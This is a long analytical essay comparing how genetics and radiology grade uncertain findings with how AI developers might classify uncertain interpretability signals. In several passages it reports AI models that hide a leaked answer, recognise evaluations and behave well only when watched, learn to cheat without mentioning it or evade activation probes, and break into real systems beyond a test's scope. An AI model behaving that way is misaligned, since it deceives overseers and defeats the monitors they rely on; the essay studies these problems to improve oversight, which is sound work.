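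The number of such results grows with the size of the test. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, examined the results of 1.69 million people, whose tests covered 79 genes on average. Of these people, 41% had at least one VUS, and 32% had uncertain variants as their only finding. As panels grew, more people received only uncertain results, while the share who received a diagnosis stayed below 20%. This suggests that beyond some point a wider search mostly adds uncertainty. It doesn't prove that the extra genes were useless, because people who choose larger panels may have illnesses that are harder to diagnose.

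### When a laboratory should report

In March 2026, the ACMG approved a statement on when laboratories should report a VUS. Mighton and colleagues recommend reporting one if the patient has symptoms and the variant is relevant to those symptoms. They recommend that laboratories generally leave it out when the person has no symptoms, as with newborns without matching signs of disease and people who join a population screening programme, or when the variant is unrelated to the reason for the test.

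The main reason is that the prior probability is lower in a person without symptoms, so the same evidence makes a variant much less likely to be pathogenic than it would be in a sick patient. The doctor also has less information when the family is healthy, because there is no illness to compare the variant with.

Some cases fall in between. A healthy woman with several relatives who have had breast cancer has a higher prior probability, for example, and Mighton and colleagues suggest that laboratories could offer some panels in two versions, with and without uncertain variants. They also allow exceptions. A laboratory may report a VUS-high in one partner if the other carries a pathogenic variant in the same gene for a recessive disease, which a child develops only by inheriting a faulty copy from each parent. The prior probability is no higher than usual, but the couple can use the information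 and further tests are available.

The working group tested its proposals in a survey that drew 828 responses from 43 countries. Most respondents supported almost all of the proposals. The exception was a proposal not to report uncertain results from one type of chromosome test done after birth when they had no link to symptoms or family history; 46% agreed and 34% disagreed. The 36 patients and patient representatives generally wanted more reported than doctors or laboratory staff did.

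Mighton and colleagues caution that these 36 came through advocacy organisations and may not speak for most patients. The professionals also chose to take part, and most respondents worked in the United States. A larger survey could correct for this, but it couldn't settle who is right, because the groups may value different things. Laboratory staff see the burden of thousands of follow-ups that lead nowhere, while a family that has searched for a diagnosis for years may gladly risk a false lead for a chance at the right answer.

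Laboratories can examine many genes and still report few variants. About a third of panel reports contain a VUS, according to Mighton and colleagues. *The landscape of reported VUS* gives a rate of inconclusive results of about 22% for tests that read the whole genome or all of its protein-coding parts. The rate is lower even though these tests cover far more genes, probably because laboratories report only the variants that fit the patient's symptoms.

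### A list of what to report unasked

A laboratory that reads a whole genome could also check for diseases the patient shows no sign of. The ACMG lists genes that it recommends laboratories deliberately check, whatever the reason for the test, and calls the results secondary findings. The list began in 2013 with 56 genes, and version 3.3, from 2025, has 84. They include BRCA1, BRCA2, and genes behind inherited heart disease and very high cholesterol. A gene generally qualifies if its variants cause serious illness that doctors can prevent or treat when they know of it early. Patients can decline the search.

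Laboratories report a secondary finding only if the variant is pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Suppose a laboratory finds the same BRCA2 variant in a woman with breast cancer and in a man whose genome it is sequencing because he has epilepsy. The woman's report should include the variant even if it is a VUS, but the man's should include it only if it is pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The list limits secondary findings to those that have strong evidence and that someone can usefully act on.

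### Recording without acting

Some evidence about a finding comes only from following it up, and leaving the finding out of a report can prevent that. Many disease-causing variants are each found in only one family. If the laboratory doesn't report such a variant, nobody tests the parents, and the variant may stay uncertain permanently. Mighton and colleagues give this as a reason to report uncertain variants in patients with symptoms.

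For the rest, they ask laboratories to send every variant they interpret to ClinVar, including those they don't report, so that another laboratory that finds the variant in a sick patient can use the record. Laboratories can then keep a finding without telling the patient about it. This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because adding a variant to a database doesn't get a parent's blood tested. Mighton and colleagues accept this limitation for VUS-low variants, where they expect shared data and more diverse population databases to be the cheapest way to get an answer.

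A rule against reporting variants of uncertain significance (VUSs) would affect some populations more than others. Chen and colleagues found one VUS for roughly every 46 genes tested in Pacific Islanders, compared with one for every 71 in Ashkenazi Jews. The rule would hide more results from the people whom geneticists have studied least. They would be spared more false alarms but would have fewer chances to help resolve their own variants.

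### Screening a model

No AI developer seems to have adopted such a reporting rule, so what follows is an inference from medicine. Suppose routine monitoring counts as screening, and investigating bad behaviour counts as testing a patient who has symptoms. Under the ACMG's rule, a developer would then report an uncertain internal finding only if it helped explain misconduct that was already visible. The developer would report the verbalizer's "Avoid suspicion", because the model had demonstrably hidden a leaked answer. It would not report the "guilt" signal from the case of the emptied files, because that signal came from routine monitoring and the workaround was valid.

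Wider monitoring raises the same problem as larger gene panels. If each feature flags 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts and the features are independent, a monitor with 20 features flags about 18% of them. Real features overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but each added feature still flags more transcripts to sort through. A developer could draw up a short list in advance, like the ACMG's, of signals to report even when nobody was looking for them. Each signal on the list would need a well-tested meaning and a remedy. Grader awareness might qualify, because suppressing it changed the model's behaviour, but most of the others probably wouldn't yet.

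The case for looking less is weaker for AI models than in medicine. Flagging a transcript doesn't cause the anxiety that a medical finding can cause a patient, and a reader can immediately check whether the model did anything wrong. The screening signal therefore only has to identify which transcripts to read.

Selective reporting is harder to trust from an AI developer than from a genetics laboratory, because the developer has a commercial interest in its model looking safe, while the laboratory has little to gain from calling a patient's variant harmless. If a developer leaves out uncertain findings, outsiders can't tell whether it is being cautious or hiding something. But if it publishes everything, readers could easily take "weighing sabotage" as the model's real intention, even though Anthropic warned against that reading. Some doctors make a similar mistake when they take a VUS as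 a weak positive. A developer could compromise by setting its reporting rule before the results come in and letting outside auditors see the full record.

### When treatment hides the signal

Welch's argument is strongest where a finding leads to harmful treatment. For a model, the nearest equivalent to needless surgery is training it to stop producing an uncertain signal. A model penalised for activating a "deception" feature may learn to deceive without activating it. This risk is higher when deception improves the model's task score, because the model can then keep the higher score and avoid the penalty.

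This has happened in experiments with written reasoning: when researchers penalised models for writing about their plans to cheat, some kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Researchers have also succeeded in deliberately training models to keep a forbidden behaviour while evading probes of their activations. Neither kind of experiment shows how often this would happen if a developer applied light training pressure to one feature. But they do show that a monitor detecting nothing after such training is poor evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

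Training against a signal is worse than surgery for DCIS in one respect, because it may damage the only test that could show whether the training worked. Removing a lesion that would never have spread harms the woman, but the pathologist can examine the tissue, and mammograms can still find new cancers.

A developer can often fix the cause of a signal without deciding what the signal means, as Anthropic did when it repaired faulty training tasks. In the case of the emptied files, the developer would give the model the deletion tool it should have had. This repair is useful whether or not the "guilt" reflected wrongdoing, and it leaves the feature intact for later checks.

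If a developer still wanted to train against a signal, it could first run a trial like COMET. Unlike a patient, a model can be copied, so the developer could penalise the signal in some copies, continue the same training without the penalty in others, and compare how often each group misbehaves. It would have to compare behaviour because the penalty makes the signal unreliable. It would also need several copies in each group, because training runs vary by chance, and tests that the copies don't recognise as tests, because the penalised copies might have learned to behave well only when tested.

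## The case that the medical schemes do not carry over to AI

A sceptic can accept everything that geneticists and radiologists have learned about uncertain findings and still deny that it applies to language models. A tumour grows the same way whether or not anyone scans it, a genetic variant is the same in every family that carries it, and the laboratory that classifies the variant has no product to release. None of these things is true of AI models. Nobody seems to have made this case in full, so this section combines published criticism of developers' safety assessments with inference.

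### A tumour does not know about the scan

When a mammogram misses a cancer, the cause is usually physical, such as a very small tumour or dense tissue in front of it. An AI model, however, may pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. A model with something to hide would have the most reason to behave well during the test, so the test would work worst on the models it is meant to catch.

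Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model has a harmful tendency. Its test catches the tendency 90% of the time and never flags a harmless model, so a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. But if a model with the tendency recognises the test 80% of the time, and behaves well whenever it does, the test catches the tendency only 18% of the time, and a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%. Repeating the test won't help much if the model can recognise it by the same clue every time.

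METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised this concern about a real model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and evaluation awareness is less likely to be a factor in ordinary use.

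Medicine has a mild version of this problem. Many people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors send them home with a monitor. Developers can similarly watch a model in real use. They can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested, although Anthropic's attempts have given mixed results. Internal signals are probably harder to fake than behaviour, but they can also miss problems, because a model that plans nothing harmful during a test has no plan for a probe to detect.

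Believing that something is a test does not always improve a model's behaviour either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live and Claude models broke into real companies' systems.

The argument weakens good test results more than bad ones. A developer learns little when a model behaves well in a test it has recognised, but misbehaviour in such a test still needs an explanation. Without evidence from real use, a developer should therefore be slow to reclassify a suspicious finding as "benign" because later tests found no problems.

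### A variant stays the same and a model does not

Geneticists can pool evidence from different families that carry the same variant. Developers can't pool evidence about internal findings as easily across models, because each model needs its own dictionary of features. A "guilt" feature in Claude Mythos Preview and a feature with the same label in a later model are different directions, and they may respond to different things.

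Running the same model many times doesn't solve this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with a later model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine runs, affecting real people and organisations. Allowing for chance, that implies a misconduct rate of roughly 11% to 35% in this exercise. But 43 runs of one model are more like 43 measurements of one patient than like 43 patients, and they are little help in predicting how the next model would behave. Developers also lack an answer key, a collection of past findings whose outcomes are now known.

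But geneticists seldom have many families to study either. The points system assigns a weight to each kind of evidence, so a good laboratory test counts even for a variant nobody has seen before. Developers could try to do the same with a steering result that holds up against control directions. But they would have to recheck the weight with each new generation of models and tools, which geneticists rarely need to do for a test that works.

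Radiology is a closer match than genetics for a model that keeps changing. No two tumours are identical, so radiologists grade a type of appearance on a particular date, and the next scan can replace the grade. A developer could likewise classify a pattern in one snapshot of a model and let that classification expire after further training.

Anthropic has used a related rule when assessing dangerous abilities. It tested several snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they had different strengths. Its final assessment took into account every score that any snapshot had achieved, an approach it called conservative. Applying this rule to internal findings would mean keeping a worrying signal from an early snapshot under consideration until somebody had looked for it in the released model.

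Because of this objection, however, the medical numbers can't be applied to AI. Radiologists can defend the 2% limit for "probably benign" with records of tens of thousands of women. Nobody has comparable records for features, so a developer that adopted the same limit would be using a precise number without the evidence to justify it.

### A developer has a product to release

A developer that explains away a worrying finding can release its model on time.

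An uncertain class could make this worse. The rule for a VUS is not to act on it, so a developer that followed the rule would go ahead with the release. The developer could sincerely call the finding uncertain without having to claim it was harmless, and the class would end up holding unwelcome findings that no one acts on.

Published examples give this argument some support. An outside critique of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card objects to several reassuring conclusions that the card's own findings put in doubt. One concerns a steering experiment that increased deception and omissions. Anthropic took the increase to mean that awareness of being tested may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. The critic finds this less comforting than it sounds, because some of the model's honesty would then depend on being watched.

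The effect may also have had nothing to do with awareness. Suppressing one meaningless control direction reduced the model's spoken awareness about as much as suppressing the real ones. If so, the experiment may not have isolated awareness and can't support Anthropic's reassurance. The critic argues that the audits become weaker evidence on either reading.

The critique also questions Anthropic's decision not to write a new risk report for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic justified by saying the model didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview in capability. Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two tests related to chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic discounted those results. Anthropic may have been right to do so, since a model can score higher on two narrow tests without being more dangerous overall. The critic doesn't argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The critique is decent evidence that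 a developer may interpret its results generously. It is poor evidence that a developer hides them, because the evidence against Anthropic's conclusions comes from Anthropic's own card, which the critic calls more transparent than most.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is harder to judge. Anthropic reported a "substantially improved safety profile" compared with earlier models. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and tended to behave unusually well when it did, so the improvement could have come from better training or from being better at recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness, some misbehaviour returned. Anthropic still concluded that the model had improved, which may well be right, and the company deserves credit for running an experiment that could have embarrassed it.

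The same question came up a year later. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. If a developer and a government tester can't agree on the cause, "uncertain" seems the appropriate class, whichever of them turns out to be right.

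Uncertainty about a model's dangerous capabilities can be made to count against the developer. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Sonnet 4.5 needed a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, so it applied them as a precaution. No similar rule seems to exist for an unexplained finding inside a model.

### What the withheld examples suggest

The critique of Opus 4.8 could use only what Anthropic had published. METR's October 2026 review is a better test of the incentive argument because the reviewers also saw material Anthropic had withheld. The review concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low.

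Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

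This is the best published evidence for the sceptic, because the public version gave readers too favourable a picture of the monitoring, whatever Anthropic's reason for withholding the examples. The evidence doesn't show what that reason was, and it may have been a good one, since a list of gaps in a monitor could help people get round it.

The risk report also runs into the double-counting problem from genetics. Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds:

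- its experience with earlier models
- experiments with deliberately bad training
- the training methods it used for the new models
- the alignment assessment

Anthropic says only that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four modest grounds can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If it is, the assessment of the new models and the good record of the earlier ones could both be too favorable for the same reason, so these grounds may not be independent.

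Other disclosures count against the sceptic, because a company interested only in reassurance would have left them out. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses further admissions, including that Anthropic had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

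However, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that account. Together, the examples suggest that Anthropic discloses a good deal but sometimes favours the more comfortable interpretation. That is a problem for a grading scheme, because whoever classifies a finding has to choose between interpretations.

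### Whether an outsider could assign the class

The obvious remedy is to have somebody else decide, and METR already does part of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from misaligned AI agents inside companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. In May, METR (2026) published its view that a section of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

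The October review was still far from an independent second reading. Jurkovic and colleagues, who describe it as relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.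 METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but its readers couldn't check most of the evidence.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times, but outsiders can't tell whether these ties have softened its criticism. This is a good reason not to make METR the only classifier, but a weaker reason to leave the job with the developer, whose conflict of interest is larger.

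Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, describes a more basic obstacle in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An outside classifier would have the same trouble, because being independent would not give it the criteria it needs. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluator as well as the company. Geneticists already have something like this in ClinVar, where one laboratory can see that another has classified the same variant differently.

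### Experiments that no patient could undergo

AI researchers also have some large advantages over doctors. The COMET trial needed nearly a thousand women because each woman could start with surgery or monitoring, but not both, and two groups of women are never exactly alike. A developer can stop a model halfway through a task and continue from that point hundreds of times, with and without one change. If the change cuts the rate of misconduct from 20% to 10%, about 200 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

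To investigate the emptied files, a developer could return to the moment just before the model emptied them and prepare two versions of the instructions, one in which the user explicitly allows emptying the files and one in which the user forbids it. If the "guilt" feature is more active when the user forbids it, the feature probably tracks permission. If it is equally active in both versions, it may respond to makeshift solutions instead. The developer could then suppress the feature and see whether the model empties the files more often, which would suggest that the feature had made the model less likely to do so. A geneticist would need the same person with and without the variant to get equivalent evidence.

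Such experiments also partly address the problem of models recognizing tests, because a developer can start them from real sessions. According to the Opus 4.8 system card, the model found audits built from real sessions more realistic than fully simulated ones, but less realistic than real use.

Developers can search old records on a scale no hospital could match. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents missed one, so it scanned about 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic had noticed the gap in its first search while preparing transcripts for METR, which is a small point in favour of having outsiders request transcripts.

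All of this requires access to the model. A reviewer who sees only a written report, as METR's reviewers did in October, can judge the developer's reasoning but can't rerun the episode. An outsider classifying findings would need to run experiments, or at least choose which ones the developer runs. Otherwise, the developer could leave a finding uncertain by never testing it.

### How much of the comparison survives

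None of these arguments defeats the whole comparison. Test recognition comes closest, because a clean test result loses most of its value if the model may have recognised the test, and graders then have few other grounds for calling a finding benign. The comparison would fail completely if models recognised tests without leaving any internal trace and misbehaved only rarely in real use, since there would then be almost no evidence to grade. Current models still leave traces that Anthropic can detect and sometimes suppress.

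Because training changes a model, the classes assigned to findings need to expire, and the medical percentages need to be replaced with new ones. The rules against double counting still apply because they concern how to combine evidence.

Because of the conflict of interest, someone outside the developer should classify the findings, and the default for an uncertain finding should differ from the one for a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). If an uncertain finding could have serious consequences, the developer should face added requirements, such as tighter limits on what the model can access or an experiment to finish before release, until somebody resolves it. The developer would then have a reason to find out what the finding means.

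## Do the classes mean what they say? Agreement and calibration

Having an outsider classify a finding helps only if a second outsider would put the same finding in the same class. The classes also have to be calibrated, so that about nine in ten findings classified as 90% likely to be harmful turn out to be harmful. Agreement doesn't guarantee calibration, because laboratories that all apply the same faulty rule will agree on wrong classifications.

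### Thirty variants and 28 laboratories

The best recent evidence on agreement in genetics comes from a trial run of the draft SVC v4.0 standard, which replaces lists of criteria with points. Biesecker and colleagues gave 30 variants to curators, the specialists who classify variants, at 28 laboratories and research centres. Each variant received 26 classifications on average. The organisers also supplied the evidence, including the clinical data and what was known about how the gene causes disease, so any differences came from how curators applied the rules rather than from which papers they had found.

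Agreement here means the share of curators who chose the most common class. It depends heavily on how finely one divides the scale:

| Scale | Classes | Variants with over 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 levels | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic; uncertain; benign or likely benign | 28 of 30 |
| 5 levels | The usual five classes | 21 of 30 |
| 7 levels | The five classes, with the uncertain one split in three | 19 of 30 |

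Most of the drop comes from curators disagreeing over whether a variant was "pathogenic" or "likely pathogenic", or "benign" or "likely benign". Those disagreements matter little to patients, since doctors generally act on a likely pathogenic variant too. Dividing the uncertain class into three removed agreement on only two more variants. That is encouraging for the subclasses, but the trial hardly tested them, because the organisers expected only seven of the 30 variants to be uncertain and none to land in the middle subclass.

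Sixteen curators classified one deletion as likely pathogenic and ten classified it as uncertain, so whether a doctor should act on it would have depended on which laboratory tested the sample. The expected score was 7 points, just above the boundary between the two classes at 6. Three of the four variants with the lowest agreement on the seven-level scale were large deletions that leave the rest of the gene readable, and Biesecker and colleagues concluded that the draft needs clearer guidance on them.

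The organisers also asked curators whether they agreed with the class their own scoring had produced. For 20 of the 30 variants, at most two curators objected. But for one variant with only predictive evidence, all 26 curators arrived at "likely benign" and 11 thought that was wrong. The arithmetic supports the class, since a single negative point lowers the probability that a variant is pathogenic from 10% to about 5%. The objectors presumably thought that one weak piece of evidence was too little for any verdict. The trial doesn't show who was right, because it compared the curators' classifications with one another and not with patients' outcomes. Similarly, a developer who got perfect agreement on a scheme for AI findings would learn little more than that the instructions were clear.

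### How a clinic settles on a class

Real clinics don't receive their evidence already assembled. For *Reflexive standardization and the resolution of uncertainty in the genomics clinic*, Hedgecoe, Job and Clarke (2023) observed 290 meetings at one British genetics service between 2017 and 2019. The staff used the 2015 criteria, which the NHS had adopted largely because practice seemed to vary between centres.

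Sometimes the criteria worked much as intended. In one meeting, a consultant described a boy with developmental delay, small nails and tapering fingers. A laboratory scientist then went through the evidence on his variant. The variant was missing from population databases, a computer program predicted that it was damaging, and harmless changes of this kind are rare in the gene. She named the three criteria and announced that the variant was a VUS. On the later points scale, with the 2015 weights, these criteria add up to 4 points, which corresponds to a 68% probability that the variant is pathogenic.

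Harder cases left more room for judgement. Staff drew flexibly on databases, prediction programs and the research literature, and both senior and junior doctors brought variants to meetings to "crowd-source" an interpretation. Their trust in another NHS centre's practice also influenced how they applied the criteria themselves, and so whether they classified a variant as benign or pathogenic.

Hedgecoe and colleagues call this "reflexive standardization", the sociologist Stefan Timmermans's term for trusting particular experts to use a standard properly instead of trusting the standard itself. Timmermans watched an American laboratory whose scientists suspected that referring doctors often wrote "autism" when "developmental delay" was more accurate, so they also checked for developmental delay in every patient labelled autistic.

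This is often sensible, since a careful centre's opinion is worth more than a careless one's, but it makes agreement harder to interpret. If three centres report the same class, but two of them followed the third, only one centre has classified the finding independently. The observers also concentrated on difficult cases at a single service, so their account probably overstates how often judgement determines the class. Still, anyone testing agreement on AI findings would have to keep reviewers from seeing one another's conclusions or the developer's.

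Radiologists disagree too, but their disagreements are easier to score because a biopsy can show who was right. In a 1994 experiment, Joann Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. Depending on the radiologist, 74% to 96% of the women with cancer would have been called back for immediate tests, as would 11% to 65% of the women without it. BI-RADS was barely a year old, so these readers had little help from a common scheme. But the breast registry's results for category 3 suggest that a class can stay close to its stated limit on average even if individual readers differ a good deal.

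### Is "likely pathogenic" right 90% of the time?

Checking calibration requires finding out how graded findings turned out. The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification* is an interview with Yuya Kobayashi of the testing company Invitae about a study in *JAMA Network Open* that attempted this with more than two million variants. Kobayashi and his colleagues followed each variant's classification over eight years and used later classes to check earlier ones. When a variant had been classified as likely pathogenic or likely benign, new data confirmed the classification 99.9% of the time, compared with the guidelines' target of 90%.

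Some of that gap is expected, because 90% is the minimum for the class. A likely pathogenic variant has between 6 and 9 points, which corresponds to probabilities from 90% to about 99%, so a well-calibrated class would be right perhaps 95% of the time. But 99.9% is above the top of that range, which suggests that laboratories wait for stronger evidence than the label requires. Kobayashi concludes that many variants classed as uncertain must already have a probability above 90% of being pathogenic or of being benign, so patients are waiting for an answer that the evidence could support.

 

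The 99.9% figure is more doubtful than that conclusion. The later classes came from the same company, used the same detailed version of the guidelines, and reused the evidence behind the earlier ones. The point system also makes it easier to confirm a class than to contradict it. A variant that barely qualifies as likely pathogenic needs 4 more points to become pathogenic, but must lose 7 to become likely benign. If the original call was wrong, the variant may well stop in the uncertain class, and nobody will record a reversal.

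In ClinVar's records, likely pathogenic calls can look more or less than 90% reliable, depending on how variants later moved to uncertain are counted. *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* reports 36,808 likely pathogenic classifications submitted between January 2016 and July 2019. By the end of that period, laboratories had changed 796 of them, moving 625 up to pathogenic, 165 down to uncertain, and six to benign or likely benign. New evidence confirmed 99% of the reclassified calls if those moved to uncertain are left out, but only 78.5% if they count as failures. The true figure lies between the two, because some of the variants moved to uncertain will prove pathogenic.

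"Likely benign" holds up better. Laboratories revised 996 of those classifications and moved 926 to benign, which is 93% even on the stricter count. But the great majority of variants in both classes have never been reclassified, and a classification isn't confirmed just because nobody has revisited it.

A stronger check would use evidence that played no part in the original classification. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* comes closer to this. It classified variants in 40 genes using only laboratory experiments and the prediction program REVEL, and found a discordance rate of 0.66%, presumably against well-established classes, which is below the error the guidelines tolerate. Experiments on a protein don't use information about the family in which a variant was found, so agreement with them is stronger evidence than a laboratory's agreement with its own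 earlier classifications. Prediction programs are less independent, since they often learn from variants that geneticists have already classified.

In genetics, the "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" classes are probably at least as reliable as their labels imply. The same claim would mean little for the VUS class, because its range of 10% to 90% is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it.

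### A network with nothing to find

For AI, a more basic check comes before calibration: the comparison with a randomised network that guards against dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a formal test, in which researchers make many random copies and count how often one scores at least as well as the real network. If that happens *k* times in *B* copies, the probability of so good a score arising from a random network is

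p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, p is 1/21, or just under 5%. The test takes so little compute that saving compute is a poor reason to omit it.

The researchers tried it on three findings of a familiar kind. For each one, they trained probes on the activations at every layer (a stage of the network's processing) and compared them with probes trained on 100 randomised copies.

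The film-review result was the weakest. At every layer, probes on BERT, an older language model, distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews far better than chance. But no layer differed significantly from the random copies, although the later layers came closer to doing so. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in the words that enter the network.

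The geographical result held up in a retest, but it was weaker. An earlier experiment had suggested that language models hold a sort of map, because a probe could read a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. In the retest, which used the small model Pythia-160m, the representations of the names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before the network had processed them. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained model did clearly better than that, so the model had learned some geography. Comparing the probe only with guessing would have overstated how much, because a lot of the location information was already in the names.

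The models were small and the probes simple, so the results don't show how many of the findings in recent system cards would fail such a test. Passing it would also establish little. If the "guilt" feature from the emptied files outperformed a random network, that would show that training had produced something, but not that it was guilt. The comparison has to suit the claim, and the paper suggests several others, including partly trained copies of the network and shuffled labels.

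Random copies also can't help when two explanations are both right. In the paper's example, a small network has two components, A and B, which each copy the input, and its output is on whenever either component is on. A team that disables B finds that A can do the whole job and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another team disables A and concludes that it is B. Both have done the experiment properly, and preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple. A different experiment does help. Forcing either component on while the input is off turns the output on, which an explanation based only on the other component can't account for.

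In a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiment will distinguish between the candidate explanations. The paper advises reporting every explanation that still fits, not just the one the method returned. In a grading scheme, two reviewers who disagree about a finding may therefore both have sound evidence, and forcing them to choose a single label would discard some of it. In neuroscience, too, different groups that analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question got different results.

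### How far to trust the verbalizer

The verbalizer produced the most quotable evidence in Anthropic's system cards, so its accuracy matters more than any other tool's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested it on five tasks for which they knew roughly what the activations should contain. Accuracy rose during training on all five, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, the accuracy of the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

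The verbalizer's training gives some reason to be suspicious of its descriptions. Before the main training, it learns to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which had read a passage and been asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of it. The verbalizer therefore starts out good at producing plausible guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The later training should favour true descriptions, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

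They looked for a way to tell true claims from false ones. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the rebuilt activations more than deleting a false one did. This difference holds on average, but it is too noisy for a reviewer to use in judging a single phrase like "Avoid suspicion".

They also checked whether the verbalizer and the second model had developed a private code, in which words carried information unrelated to their meaning. This seems unlikely, because paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their order or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. That is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words matters, but not that each statement is true.

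For evaluation awareness, the researchers sampled 50 positions in each transcript and had a Claude model judge whether the description at each one mentioned a test. If any did, the whole transcript was marked as aware. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the Claude model 97% of the time. This high agreement concerns the content of the descriptions and doesn't show what the model being studied believed.

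The measure did move in the expected direction. Steering Opus 4.6 towards awareness raised it on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use never raised it, although several of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

The measure's absolute level means much less. Suppose that one description in 100 mentions a test for no good reason, and that these errors are independent. About 39% of transcripts would be marked as aware with 50 positions per transcript, and about 10% with ten. The measure can also read too low. In an evaluation that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, and even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion failed to mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure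 only to compare conditions, and say that a reading of 20% does not correspond to a 20% belief. They do not offer the kind of number that a class with a stated probability needs.

One of their experiments also shows how hard it can be for an outsider to repeat a result. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. This is fairly good causal evidence, but the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and doesn't seem to appear at all with the public version of the model.

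### Looking for an answer key

Evidence from outside the activations has settled a few findings, and these could be the first entries in an answer key. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such case, the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker appeared repeatedly in the verbalizer's descriptions, well before the model wrote any Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers untranslated. They then searched the training data and found such examples.

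In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's output mentioned deception at the answer but not at the words before it, so the researchers took this as a sign that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the features behind the answer suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and given that answer more weight than the calculator's. Someone grading the finding on the word "deception" would have put it in too serious a class.

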